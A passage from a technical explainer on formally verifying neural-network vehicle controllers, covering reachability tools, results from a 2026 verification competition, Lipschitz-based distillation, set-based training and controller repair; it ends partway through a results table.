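Tools also split the initial set to gain precision, because a smaller box usually produces less slack. In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach split the navigation robot's initial set into 640 boxes for one network and verified them all in parallel in 135 seconds. At that rate, a start square 1 unit wide would need 16,000 such boxes and about 56 minutes. The quadrotor took 1,024 boxes and 58 minutes. JuliaReach processed 240 boxes one after another in 66 seconds for the TORA problem, in which a rotating weight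 steadies a cart on a spring.

Splitting the initial set into a uniform grid uses as much computing time on easy regions as on hard ones. Everett and colleagues instead use simulation to decide where to split. They simulate from random starting states and draw a box around the results at each time step. They then take the piece of the initial set whose over-approximation extends furthest beyond these boxes, cut it in half and recompute the over-approximation for each half. They don't split pieces whose over-approximations already fit inside the boxes.

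Splitting can also help to choose the initial set. If the verifier returns *falsified* or *unknown* for some pieces near a wall, the remaining pieces still form a valid initial set, even if its shape is irregular. The vehicle must then determine which piece it is in before the network takes over, with enough margin for localisation error.

### Cutting the set to fit the tool

When a proof fails, the easiest remedy is to try a smaller initial set. Sasaki and colleagues report three such cuts in the 2026 competition:

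| Problem | Tool | Ranges after the cut | Share of the original volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach | 50% in two of four dimensions | 25% |
| CartPole | CORA | 40% in all four dimensions | 2.6% |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | 1% in six dimensions | One part in a trillion |

For the quadrotor, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the requirement from the full initial set, so the states that JuliaReach left out also satisfy it. For CartPole and docking, no tool has proved or disproved the requirement for the initial states that were left out.

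The competition report discloses all three cuts but records them differently. JuliaReach's results table lists the quadrotor and docking problems as *unknown*, and the text describes the smaller proofs. CORA's table lists CartPole as *verified*, with an asterisk. JuliaReach's method is clearer because the verdict refers to the original problem, so a count of the *verified* entries won't include problems that are still open.

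Shrinking the initial set after a failed run is legitimate in itself, because a proof is valid however many attempts came before it, unlike a statistical test that someone repeats until it passes. But the smaller set changes the claim about the vehicle. If the engineers also change the takeover rule so that the network never takes control in the part they removed, they have made a real design decision, and something else must drive the vehicle there. If they change only the numbers they give the tool, the vehicle will still start from states that no proof covers.

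A safety case should therefore state which initial set the engineers intended before verification began, what verdict it got, which set they finally used and why. It should also describe the part they removed, including any failing runs that start there, and explain what the vehicle does if it is in that part, such as stopping or handing over to a driver. An enlarged target region needs the same disclosure because it also makes the requirement easier to prove.

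A safety case should state what share of the intended set the proof covers by volume. In CartPole's four dimensions, a proof that covers 40% of each radius covers less than 3% of the volume. If the start region is split into boxes, the safety case should report the *verified*, *unknown* and *falsified* boxes separately. For example, if 430 of 500 equal-sized boxes are verified, 50 are unknown and 20 are falsified, the proof covers 86% of the region, and a map should show where the other 70 boxes are.

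Comparing sets by volume assumes that all starts are equally likely, which is seldom true. Suppose CartPole's starts followed an independent normal distribution in each dimension, and the original ranges extended two standard deviations either side of the mean. The smaller set would then contain about 13% of the starts that fall in the original set, five times its share of the volume. If engineers have records of where the vehicle starts, they can report the share of starts covered as well as the share of volume.

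A coverage percentage also doesn't show which ranges in the initial set have zero width. The navigation robot always starts with a heading and speed of exactly zero, and the quadrotor starts with all its angles and rotation rates at zero. A proof can cover 100% of such a set and still not apply to a robot turned by a hundredth of a degree, so the safety case should list every range next to the percentage.

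## How does a tool compute where the vehicle can go?

A verification tool works through the horizon one control step at a time. It repeats the same few operations at every step, and stops when it reaches a verdict or when its set has grown too large to be useful. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) set out the procedure in *ReachNN*. For the corridor car, one round goes like this:

1. Take a set that contains every position and heading the car could have at this reading. In the first round, this is the initial set.
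2. Enclose the network's output by finding limits that are certain to contain the steering command for every state in the set.
3. Hold the command until the next reading.
4. Enclose the car's motion during that time, usually in several shorter time steps. Each one adds a segment to the flowpipe.
5. Check each segment against the avoid set and the target.
6. Start the next round from the set at the end of the control step.

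Tools hold the command constant by adding it to the state variables and setting its rate of change to zero (u̇ = 0). Each car in the set then keeps the command it received at the reading.

Enclosing the motion is harder because most equations of motion have no exact solution that a tool could write down. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the usual guess-and-check method. The tool first computes an approximate path as a polynomial in time and the starting state. It then guesses an interval for the error and runs the polynomial plus this interval through the equations of motion. If the resulting error fits inside the guessed interval, that interval is a valid bound. Otherwise, the tool widens the interval and tries again.

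Under a constant command u, the corridor car's heading at time t is exactly θ₀ + ut, but the tool has to approximate the cosine and sine in the other two equations. If it replaces cos θ with 1 − θ²/2, the error is at most θ⁴/24, which is about 0.0003 for headings up to 0.3 radians and 0.04 for headings up to 1 radian. A wider set therefore gives a less accurate enclosure, which makes the next set even wider.

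A segment that misses every obstacle is safe, and one that partly overlaps an obstacle leaves the verdict *unknown*. A segment that lies wholly inside an obstacle proves a collision, because the segment contains every position the car could occupy.

### Why a range of steering commands is not enough

The simplest way to enclose the network's output is to compute its lowest and highest values over the current set of states. But this discards which state receives which command, and a controller works by giving different commands in different states.

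Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to the left or right of the centre line, and at every control step the network moves it back by half its offset. After one step, the car is within 0.5 metres of the line. If a tool uses only the range of possible commands, which move the car up to half a metre left or right, it has to allow for a car that is 1 metre to the left and moves another half metre left. Its set therefore grows to 1.5 metres on each side. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the line, but the tool's set extends 58 metres on each side.

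The tool can avoid this by keeping a formula for the command instead of a range. If y is the offset, the tool might find that the network moves the car by −0.5y + e, where the error e is at most 0.05 metres. The new offset is then 0.5y + e, which is at most 0.55 metres after one step. Even if the error limit stays at 0.05 metres, the set of possible offsets shrinks to about 0.1 metres on each side after ten steps.

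Early tools often bounded the network's output first, then passed the bounds to separate software that computed the motion. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, these approaches frequently had large over-approximation errors. In *ReachNN*, Huang and colleagues compared enclosing the network's output with bare ranges and with polynomials on a system with two state variables, using Flow* to compute the motion in both cases. With ranges, the computed set grew out of control within about 25 steps, whereas with polynomials the tool proved that the system reaches its target at step 35.

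A tool can also lose information between steps if it replaces each result with a plain box. The extra growth this causes is called the wrapping effect. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the turned square is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. The tool then turns that box at the next step and draws a larger box around it. After eight steps the real square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

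To limit it, tools write the current state as a function of the state at time zero and carry that function forward at each step. This keeps a car that started on the left edge of the initial set distinguishable from one that started on the right. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes tracking this dependence over many control steps as the main challenge in computing these sets.

### ReachNN's polynomial and its error bound

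ReachNN, the 2019 prototype of ReachNN*, checked the corridor car. It replaces the network with a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted average of the network's outputs at evenly spaced points. For one input x between 0 and 1, and degree d, the polynomial is:

P(x) = Σₖ Φ(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,  k = 0, …, d

Here Φ is the network and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. With degree 1, the polynomial is a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends. With three inputs and degree 3 in each, it uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 outputs. The construction needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any mixture of neuron types, whereas a Taylor polynomial needs derivatives, which a ReLU lacks at zero.

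The polynomial is useful in a proof only with a guaranteed limit on its distance from the network. To find one, ReachNN divides the current box into a grid of cells and compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each cell. The error bound is:

ε = L · √( Σⱼ ((uⱼ − lⱼ)/pⱼ)² ) + maxₖ |P(cₖ) − Φ(cₖ)|

In this formula, lⱼ and uⱼ are the box's lower and upper limits along axis j, pⱼ is the number of cells along that axis, cₖ is the centre of cell k, and L is the network's Lipschitz bound.

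The second term is the largest error the tool measured, and the first term covers the points between measurements. Between any state in a cell and the cell's centre, the network's output changes by at most L times the distance. So does the polynomial's, because a Bernstein polynomial has the same Lipschitz bound as the network it approximates. The distance is at most half the cell's diagonal, so the two changes add up to at most L times the full diagonal, whose length is the square root in the formula.

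Fan and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound of 244.3 for the corridor car's original network and 13.1 for the distilled one. The initial box is 0.1 wide in all three dimensions. With 10 cells per axis, each cell is 0.01 wide and its diagonal is about 0.0173, which gives the first two results below.

| | Original network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound L | 244.3 | 13.1 |
| First term with 10 cells per axis (1,000 samples) | 4.23 | 0.23 |
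| Samples needed to reduce the first term to 0.01 | About 76 billion | About 12 million |

The steering command ranges from −1 to 1, so an error bound of 4.23 is weaker than the steering limits. To match the distilled network's error bound of 0.23 by sampling alone, the original network would need a grid about 18.6 times finer along each axis, which means 18.6³, or about 6,500, times as many points.

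Even a bound of 0.23 is too loose for a proof. The car needs at least 6.6 time units to reach the target, and a steering error of 0.23 in the same direction throughout would turn it about 1.5 radians off course. The distilled network therefore needs a finer grid too. It also needs more samples as the set grows. For the same precision, a box 0.5 wide needs 125 times as many samples as a box 0.1 wide.

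More samples can't reduce the second term below the true distance between the polynomial and the network. Reducing it further requires a higher-degree polynomial or a smaller box. A theoretical bound requires no sampling, but with degree 3 in each input it is 12.2 for the original network and 0.66 for the distilled one.

The Lipschitz bound is itself an over-estimate. The basic method finds a limit on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiplies these limits. Three layers with a limit of 6.25 each give a bound of 244, even if no difference is stretched by the maximum in all three. ReachNN tightens this somewhat by accounting for which values can reach each layer. But ReachNN can still return *unknown* because L is pessimistic, not because of anything the network does.

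Sampling suits graphics processors, which perform the same calculation on many points at once. For ReachNN*, Fan and colleagues moved the sampling to a graphics processor, which made verification 7 to 422 times faster on their test problems. But the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten cells per axis, the corridor car needs 1,000 points and an aircraft with 12 state variables needs a trillion. In *POLAR*, Huang and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind do not scale beyond a few inputs.

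### How current tools enclose the network and the motion

Most newer tools analyze the network layer by layer. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function, such as a ReLU, to each sum. The functions are harder to enclose than the sums, which are easy, but each function has only one input, so the number of samples or pieces no longer becomes unmanageable.

Linear bound propagation encloses each function between two straight lines. For example, a ReLU outputs zero when its input z is negative and z otherwise. If z lies between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 is never below the ReLU, and a line az with any slope a from 0 to 1 is never above it. The upper line is at most 0.5 too high, at z = 0. If z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper line becomes (z + 0.1)/2, which is at most 0.05 too high. If z is never negative, the ReLU is a straight line and there is no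 error.

CROWN, the best-known method of this type, starts from the network's output and works back to its input, replacing each function with whichever line keeps the overall bound valid. The result is a pair of linear formulas. For the corridor car, they might look like this:

0.3 − 0.8y − 1.1θ ≤ u ≤ 0.4 − 0.8y − 1.1θ

These bounds show that the car steers further right as y or θ increases, which a range alone would not. The slopes a can be chosen freely, and alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts them to make the bounds as tight as possible. CROWN-Reach applies this method to closed loops and uses Flow* to compute the motion.

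Flow* and JuliaReach enclose the motion with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval, like the approximation of the cosine above. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. Multiplication is similar, but the tool also moves terms whose degree is too high into the error interval. *POLAR* extended Taylor models to the network by approximating each ReLU with a one-input Bernstein polynomial. It also keeps some error terms as formulas for longer, so they grow less through the layers.

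CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. In the plane, two such vectors give a parallelogram. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can be curved. For example, the points (a, a²) for a from −1 to 1 form a curve with no area, whereas the smallest box around them has an area of 2. Because both coordinates use the same factor a, the set also preserves the dependence between them. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network.

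immrax takes a simpler approach, interval embedding. It gives every state variable a lower and an upper limit and derives equations for how the limits move. For the corridor car that makes six numbers. If the heading is between 0 and 0.1 radians, the lower limit of x advances at a speed of cos 0.1, or about 0.995, and the upper limit at 1. A single simulation of the six limits then encloses every possible run. This is very fast but can be loose. On a quadrotor, Shen and Chou found that immrax's sets often became infinitely large, in up to 95% of trials, although it ran slightly faster than their own competing tool. In the 2026 competition, immrax also used a newer method that follows flat-sided shapes instead of boxes.

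Splitting the initial set tightens all of these enclosures. Shen and Chou's tool reduced the average volume of a quadrotor's computed sets from 92 to 28 by cutting the initial set into eight pieces. Computation time on a graphics processor rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Splitting helped much less on a robot arm with ten joints. With 512 pieces, the computed range of the arm's tip along one axis fell from 0.84 to 0.74, while 100,000 simulated runs covered a range of only 0.48.

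### What the tools achieved in the 2026 competition

In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 problems, using the same hardware for all of them. The two problems that most resemble ordinary driving gave these times:

| Tool | Network | Motion | Cruise control | Unicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | 3.2 s | 8.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | 2.9 s | 10.5 s |
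| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | 0.5 s | 7.1 s |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Interval embedding | 0.1 s | No result |

All the times in the table are for successful proofs over 50 control steps or, for immrax, over the same five seconds of continuous control. For the unicycle, JuliaReach split the initial set into 21 boxes.

The ranking changes from problem to problem. On the TORA problem with a sigmoid network, JuliaReach took 0.15 seconds, CORA 4.7 and CROWN-Reach 7.1. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour. These times exclude the work of preparing each run. CORA's developers tuned its settings for all the problems, and JuliaReach's tolerances and polynomial degrees differ from one problem to the next. Engineers with a new vehicle would have to find suitable settings themselves.

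immrax's times are not directly comparable, because it treats the network as acting continuously, as in the pendulum problem described earlier. Its cruise-control proof therefore covers a slightly different car from the other three. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already attributed differing results on the pendulum and one other problem to this assumption a year before.

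The 2025 round used the same 12 problems and hardware, and included a fifth tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts. The main difference was speed. JuliaReach's time fell from 16 to 7 seconds on the unicycle and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. Those gains came from rewriting its Taylor-model software, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old version. The rewrite did not enable JuliaReach to solve new problems.

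The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, whereas a controller that works from camera images has thousands of inputs. Tools that check a network in isolation can handle much larger ones. In a closed loop, however, the tool has to enclose the network's outputs again at every control step, and the errors in each enclosure carry over to the next.

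CartPole's controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 control steps, ten times as many as the cruise-control problem. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on CartPole because of this high frequency. For the docking problem, which also remains unsolved, they attribute the difficulty to the speed limit's nonlinear formula. No other problem in the competition has a requirement like it.

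### New methods in 2026

Three methods published in 2026 each address a different source of excess. The first, CLIPPER, from *Closing the Loop* by Akinwande and colleagues, joins all the control steps into one calculation, with a copy of the network and the plant model for each step. It can then propagate linear bounds through the whole chain. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the set at any step or split the input range of a single neuron. With the same number of pieces, splitting during the run made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set.

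Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. It proved the requirement in six of the eight instances where the requirement holds, and computed reachable sets for the four where it fails. CLIPPER therefore handled 10 of the 12 instances, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. It was faster than CORA on cruise control (half a second compared with 60 seconds) but slower on the unicycle (79 seconds compared with 13). One likely reason for the slower unicycle result is that CLIPPER describes its sets as upright boxes, which are subject to the wrapping effect when the vehicle turns.

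These results are for plant models that move in discrete time steps, so the running times can't be compared with those from the competition. The verdicts can differ too. CORA proved the continuous version of the quadrotor problem in 33 seconds, but no tool, including CORA, solved the discrete-time version.

According to Shen and Chou, earlier methods that combine Taylor models with CROWN, including CROWN-Reach, typically lose information because they reduce the Taylor model to a box before passing it to the network. Their tool, DiffReach, avoids this reduction by requiring CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The two bounds then form a linear formula plus an error interval, which is already a Taylor model.

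DiffReach also restricts its polynomials to a fixed, nearly linear form that suits graphics processors. It computed 100 steps for a swarm of six quadrotors, which has 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds. The computed ranges for position were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou made the horizon five times longer for a quadrotor with a neural controller, the ranges became infinite in 42% of the computed runs. Splitting the ranges for the quadrotor's angles reduced this to 24%.

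Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread their error over the whole range. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of a set and can be very inaccurate towards the edges. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²), the series around zero is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, and at x = 1 each new term is 25 times larger than the last. Adding terms makes the approximation worse everywhere beyond x = 0.2. With degree 10 on the range from −1 to 1, the Taylor enclosure of this function is 30 million times wider than necessary, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times wider.

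When Xie and Alanwar switched from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials and left everything else the same, some requirements in their closed-loop tests changed from *unknown* to *verified*. Their proofs, like CLIPPER's, apply to a stepped model of the motion. The two methods give identical results if the equations contain only polynomials, and for sines and cosines the gain is at most a constant factor, so the corridor car's equations of motion would benefit little. But the car's network ends in a tanh function, whose Taylor series around zero doesn't converge for inputs beyond about 1.57, so a Chebyshev polynomial could help there when the set is wide.

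## How is a controller distilled to make it easier to verify?

A better tool can turn an *unknown* result into *verified*, and so can changing the network, as distillation does. Fan and colleagues judged how easy a network is to verify by its Lipschitz bound, because ReachNN's error bound grows with the Lipschitz bound.

Fan and colleagues first checked this choice on a small system with two state variables, using networks that imitated the same controller but had different Lipschitz bounds. With a bound of 9.34, ReachNN proved in 18 minutes that the system reaches its target. With bounds of 100 and 390 it returned *unknown*, taking 13 hours for the bound of 390. The bound made little difference to another tool, Sherlock, which verified all three of its test networks, with bounds from 8.3 to 93.6, in six seconds each. A lower bound therefore helps some tools much more than others, and Fan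 and colleagues note that their method would also work with a different measure.

### Copying the teacher

In each round of training, the program draws 100,000 random states and compares the original network's steering command for each one with the student network's. The program doesn't need the original network's training data, which helps if that network came from a supplier. The student has the same layout as the original, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, so it could in principle become an exact copy.

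Training tries to reduce two losses, where w stands for the student's adjustable weights:

J_imit(w) = average of (student's command − teacher's command)²

J_lip(w) = (L(w) − L_target)²

Fan and colleagues trained two students for the corridor car, with target bounds of 100 and 0. A network with a bound of 0 would give the same command everywhere, so a target of 0 amounts to making the bound as low as possible. The students ended with bounds of 100.0 and 13.1, respectively, compared with 244.3 for the original network.

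Close imitation limits how low the student's Lipschitz bound can go. Suppose the teacher's commands at two states 0.1 apart differ by 1.5, and the student must stay within 0.1 of the teacher at both. The student's commands then differ by at least 1.3, so its Lipschitz bound can't be less than 13. A student with a lower bound would have to deviate further from the teacher, even if the task requires that sharp change in command.

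### The bound that training lowers

The bound is the product of the layers' stretching limits, as described earlier. Each layer's limit comes from the norm ‖W‖ of its matrix of weights, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a difference. ReLU and tanh never stretch a difference further, and a sigmoid shrinks it to at most a quarter. The corridor car's network has two ReLU layers and a tanh output, so its bound is:

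L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₃‖

This product is a standard upper bound for layered networks, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, but it can be far above the true constant. One reason is that different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies sideways differences by 10 and forward differences by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. If we ignore the functions between them, the two layers together leave every difference unchanged, so the true constant is 1, while the product of the norms is 100.

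*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound holds for any activation function that doesn't stretch differences, so it also makes no use of the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each of the two layers in this network has a norm of √2, so the product is 2, twice the true constant.

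Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, according to *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026), so no known method does it quickly for every large network. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) compares the alternatives. LipSDP solves an optimisation problem to get much stronger guarantees than the product, and LipMIP is exact for ReLU networks on a limited range of inputs, but both take far more computation. CLEVER estimates the constant from samples, often closely, but gives no guarantee, so it can't support a proof. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a restricted version of LipSDP because other researchers had found counterexamples to the original.

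Distillation recomputes the bound in every round, and Fan and colleagues' plot of one training run covers about 300,000 rounds, so a formula that is quick to compute is appealing. But training then lowers the bound, which can fall without the steering becoming gentler. In the two-layer example, replacing both layers with ones that stretch nothing would cut the bound from 100 to 1 without changing any command. The drop from 244.3 to 13.1 therefore doesn't show that the student steers 19 times more gently, although ReachNN benefits from the lower bound either way.

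### Combining two gradients

To pursue both aims, Fan and colleagues adapted a rule from *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks* (2019), a paper on training a controller to solve a task in an unfamiliar way. They rejected the more obvious method, minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, because the weights are hard to tune and the sum doesn't show whether the bound could fall further without making imitation worse.

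The rule uses the gradient of each loss, an arrow that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training steps the opposite way. Suppose the student has only two weights, and call the gradients g_imit and g_lip. The program combines them into one arrow g and takes a small step against it. The step reduces a loss if g is less than 90 degrees from that loss's gradient, and leaves the loss almost unchanged at exactly 90 degrees.

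If g_imit = (2, 0) and g_lip = (3, 4), the two vectors are 53 degrees apart. Their dot product is 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6, which is positive, so one step can reduce both losses. A plain average, (2.5, 2), would point closer to the longer vector, g_lip, at 14 degrees from it and 39 from g_imit. The program instead uses the bisector, which is about 27 degrees from each, and sets the length by projecting the average onto it. This gives g = (2.8, 1.4).

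Now change g_lip to (−3, 4). The dot product is −6, so the aims conflict: a step straight against g_imit would raise J_lip. The program removes the part of g_imit that causes the conflict:

g = g_imit − (g_imit · g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²) g_lip = (1.28, 0.96)

This arrow is at right angles to g_lip, so the step improves imitation and leaves the Lipschitz loss almost unchanged.

With this rule alone, training would always favor imitation over the bound when the two conflict. Fan and colleagues therefore switch the priority once the imitation error falls below a threshold. The program then removes from g_lip the part that conflicts with g_imit, which in the example leaves g = (0, 4). The bound falls, and imitation stays almost the same. If the imitation error rises above the threshold again, the priority switches back. In their training run, the imitation error and the bound often moved in opposite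 directions, while the bound drifted down overall.

The threshold varies around a set tolerance of 0.05. In each round where the aims conflict, the program draws a candidate threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 times the tolerance. If the current error is below the candidate, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the candidate with a probability that shrinks as training goes on. This randomness is meant to keep training from getting stuck early. Training can stop when the gradients of the two aims point in exactly opposite directions, because any step that helps one aim then harms the other.

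The printed formulas need checking before anyone reimplements the method. Fan and colleagues divide by ‖g_lip‖ in the projection, but the standard formula, which *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks* also uses, divides by ‖g_lip‖². The two agree only if g_lip has length 1. In the conflict example, the printed version gives (−1.6, 4.8), and a step against that vector makes the imitation worse, although the rule is supposed to improve it. The printed test for opposite gradients, a dot product of −1, also works only for gradients of length 1, so scaling both gradients to length 1 first would fix both problems. The listing also adds g to the weights, but reducing a loss requires subtracting it.

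### What the two losses leave out

An average squared error of 0.05 can hide large individual errors. The biggest possible difference between two steering commands is 2, and its square is 4. If the student matched the teacher perfectly at 98,750 of the 100,000 sampled states and steered full left instead of full right at the other 1,250, the average squared error would be 0.05. The average also excludes states that weren't sampled.

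It's also unclear how strict the tolerance was. Fan and colleagues define the imitation loss as an average, but their listing adds up the squared errors without dividing by the number of samples. If the loss is an average, a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a typical steering error of about 0.22, or 11% of the full range. If it is a sum over 100,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.0007.

Neither loss refers to the walls, the obstacle or the target. Small steering errors can move the car a long way if they are in the same direction at every control step, and even a large error has no effect in a corner the car never visits. Lowering the bound also tends to change the steering where the teacher turned hardest, which may be where it needed to turn hard. The student with the bound of 13.1 turned more slowly than the other networks and passed closer to the square obstacle. Distillation therefore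 produces a candidate controller, and a tool still has to verify the closed loop with the student in control.

### Training on sets of states

Distillation starts from a controller that is already trained. Other methods aim for verifiability during the original training, which often uses reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for good behaviour.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train on small sets of states instead of single states. Around each state the vehicle visits, the program draws a box that covers every permitted measurement error, then computes a zonotope that encloses the network's commands for the whole box. The usual training signal improves the command at the centre, while a penalty on the zonotope's width pulls the other commands towards that command.

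Set-based training resembles lowering a Lipschitz bound, since both limit how much the command varies between nearby states. But the Lipschitz bound, computed as a product of norms, is a single number for all possible inputs. The set-based penalty applies around the states visited in training and measures a set much like the one a verifier will later compute. However, set-based training needs a reward and a simulated vehicle, while distillation needs only the original network.

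Adversarial training, an older approach, trains the network to withstand one damaging measurement error at a time. Wendl and colleagues compared standard, adversarial and set-based training on several control tasks by computing a guaranteed lower limit on each controller's total reward. Adversarially trained controllers coped well with the kind of error they had trained against, but their guaranteed reward was no better than after standard training. The set-based controllers could be verified for measurement errors up to nine times larger than the other controllers could.

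Set-based training increased training time moderately. For a navigation task, ten rounds took 2.4 seconds with standard training and 4.4 seconds with the faster set-based version. A version that also passes sets through the second network, which predicts rewards, took 12.4 seconds. Set-based training can also make controllers too cautious. For example, one quadrotor trained this way climbed more slowly and reached its goal later. Wendl and colleagues stress that the trained controller still needs to be verified.

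### Standard and robust controllers on the same task

The 2026 competition's navigation problem tests how much training matters. A robot must pass an obstacle and be near the origin after six seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues gave the tools two controllers with the same layout. The standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They describe the robust one as adversarially trained, but the procedure they outline updates the weights on entire sets of inputs, which is set-based training. The robust controller was not distilled from the standard one.

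| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | 32.6 s |

CORA was 181 times faster on the robust controller, and CROWN-Reach six times faster. Both tools proved the requirement for both controllers, so the standard controller was safe all along and merely hard to verify. Much of the extra work came from splitting the initial set. CORA had to split it repeatedly for the standard controller, and CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for that controller but only 25 for the robust one. (immrax again treated the network as acting continuously.)

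Wendl and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own tests of the task. NNV, which didn't take part in the 2026 round, verified their set-based controller in 32 minutes but couldn't verify the standard one.

These results are good evidence that training can make a controller much easier for current tools to verify. They are weaker evidence for distillation, because the robust controller had no teacher to imitate and no Lipschitz target. The competition also compares only one controller of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the times would vary between training runs.

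### Putting the verifier inside the training loop

A more direct approach is to run the verifier during training and adjust the controller until the proof succeeds. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did this, using ReachNN as the verifier for neural-network controllers. ReachNN doesn't supply a gradient, so the program nudges the controller's weights in opposite directions, computes the reachable set for each version, and measures how each set lies relative to the target and the unsafe region. It uses the difference to decide which way to move the weights.

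Training this way took about 60 updates on a cruise-control problem, compared with more than 13,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and produced a verified controller. The ordinary controller succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs, but verification returned *unknown*. However, the verified controller was a linear formula with two adjustable numbers, and the neural network in the other test had just two hidden neurons. Even for that network, each update took around a minute and a half, so training lasted more than an hour.

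Large Lipschitz constants are a problem here too. The cruise-control car has to brake and then accelerate, which requires a command that changes sharply with the state. When Wang and colleagues tried a neural network on this problem over 75 control steps, the reachable sets ReachNN computed became so loose that small changes to the weights might not affect them at all, which leaves no way to tell how the weights should be adjusted. They avoided this by using a network for the first few steps, to stay out of the unsafe region, and a linear controller after that.

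Newer tools can compute how the reachable set changes with each weight without nudging the weights. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) use CROWN this way in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. Their loss rewards reachable sets that approach the goal and penalises sets that overlap obstacles or grow large. They trained two controllers for a simple car with different penalties on set size. Both controllers drove the car almost identically, but the computed sets were much tighter with the heavier penalty.

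The aim is to make a relaxed verifier, which is fast but normally too loose, good enough. It could then run while the vehicle is driving and check new requirements as they arise, for example when an obstacle appears. Chaudhury and colleagues also penalised sets that keep changing late in a run, and obtained a controller whose set at step 23 lies inside its set at step 22. The vehicle then stays near its goal indefinitely, by the earlier argument for a set that it never leaves. But penalties only encourage these properties, so each trained controller still has to pass the check.

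Shen and Chou found the same tradeoff when they trained quadrotor controllers with their tool DiffReach. The reachable sets were much tighter, but tracking was slightly worse. Early in training, the sets can be so large that the penalty is useless as a guide, so Shen and Chou start with a one-step horizon and gradually lengthen it.

### Repairing a controller instead of retraining it

All these methods adjust weights that affect the controller's behaviour in many states at once, so fixing one manoeuvre can spoil another. ReachECO, presented in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), changes individual commands instead. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. When verification fails, it searches backwards from the failure for the latest point at which different commands would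 avoid it, then changes only the commands in the cells concerned.

On a cruise-control problem, Kresse and colleagues compared repair with retraining the same controllers until they passed. Both methods were given in advance the states that make a collision unavoidable. Repair changed the commands in about 8% of cells, compared with about 97% for retraining. An ordinary network like the corridor car's has no such cells, so its owner would have to train a controller that has them before using repair.

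ReachECO also repaired a controller for a car with the navigation robot's equations of motion. Before the repair, the controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier found a possible violation after three control steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. The simulated cars had almost never entered several of the repaired regions. The repair may have removed rare failures that simulation missed, or it may only have steered the car away from places where the over-approximation was too loose.

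## How do the results for the distilled and the original network compare?

In the corridor test, distillation changed ReachNN's result from *unknown* to *verified*, but a second tool, Verisig, returned *unknown* both before and after distillation. Verisig can't handle ReLU neurons, so Fan and colleagues trained a separate set of tanh networks for it, one original and two students, with the same imitation tolerance of 0.05.

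| Tool | Network | Lipschitz bound | Verdict | Last step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | Original | 244.3 | Unknown | 15 | 13 hours |
| ReachNN | Distilled | 100.0 | Unknown | 34 | 13,765 s |
| ReachNN | Distilled | 13.1 | Verified | 40 | 4,657 s |
| Verisig | Original | 348.6 | Unknown | 6 | 15 s |
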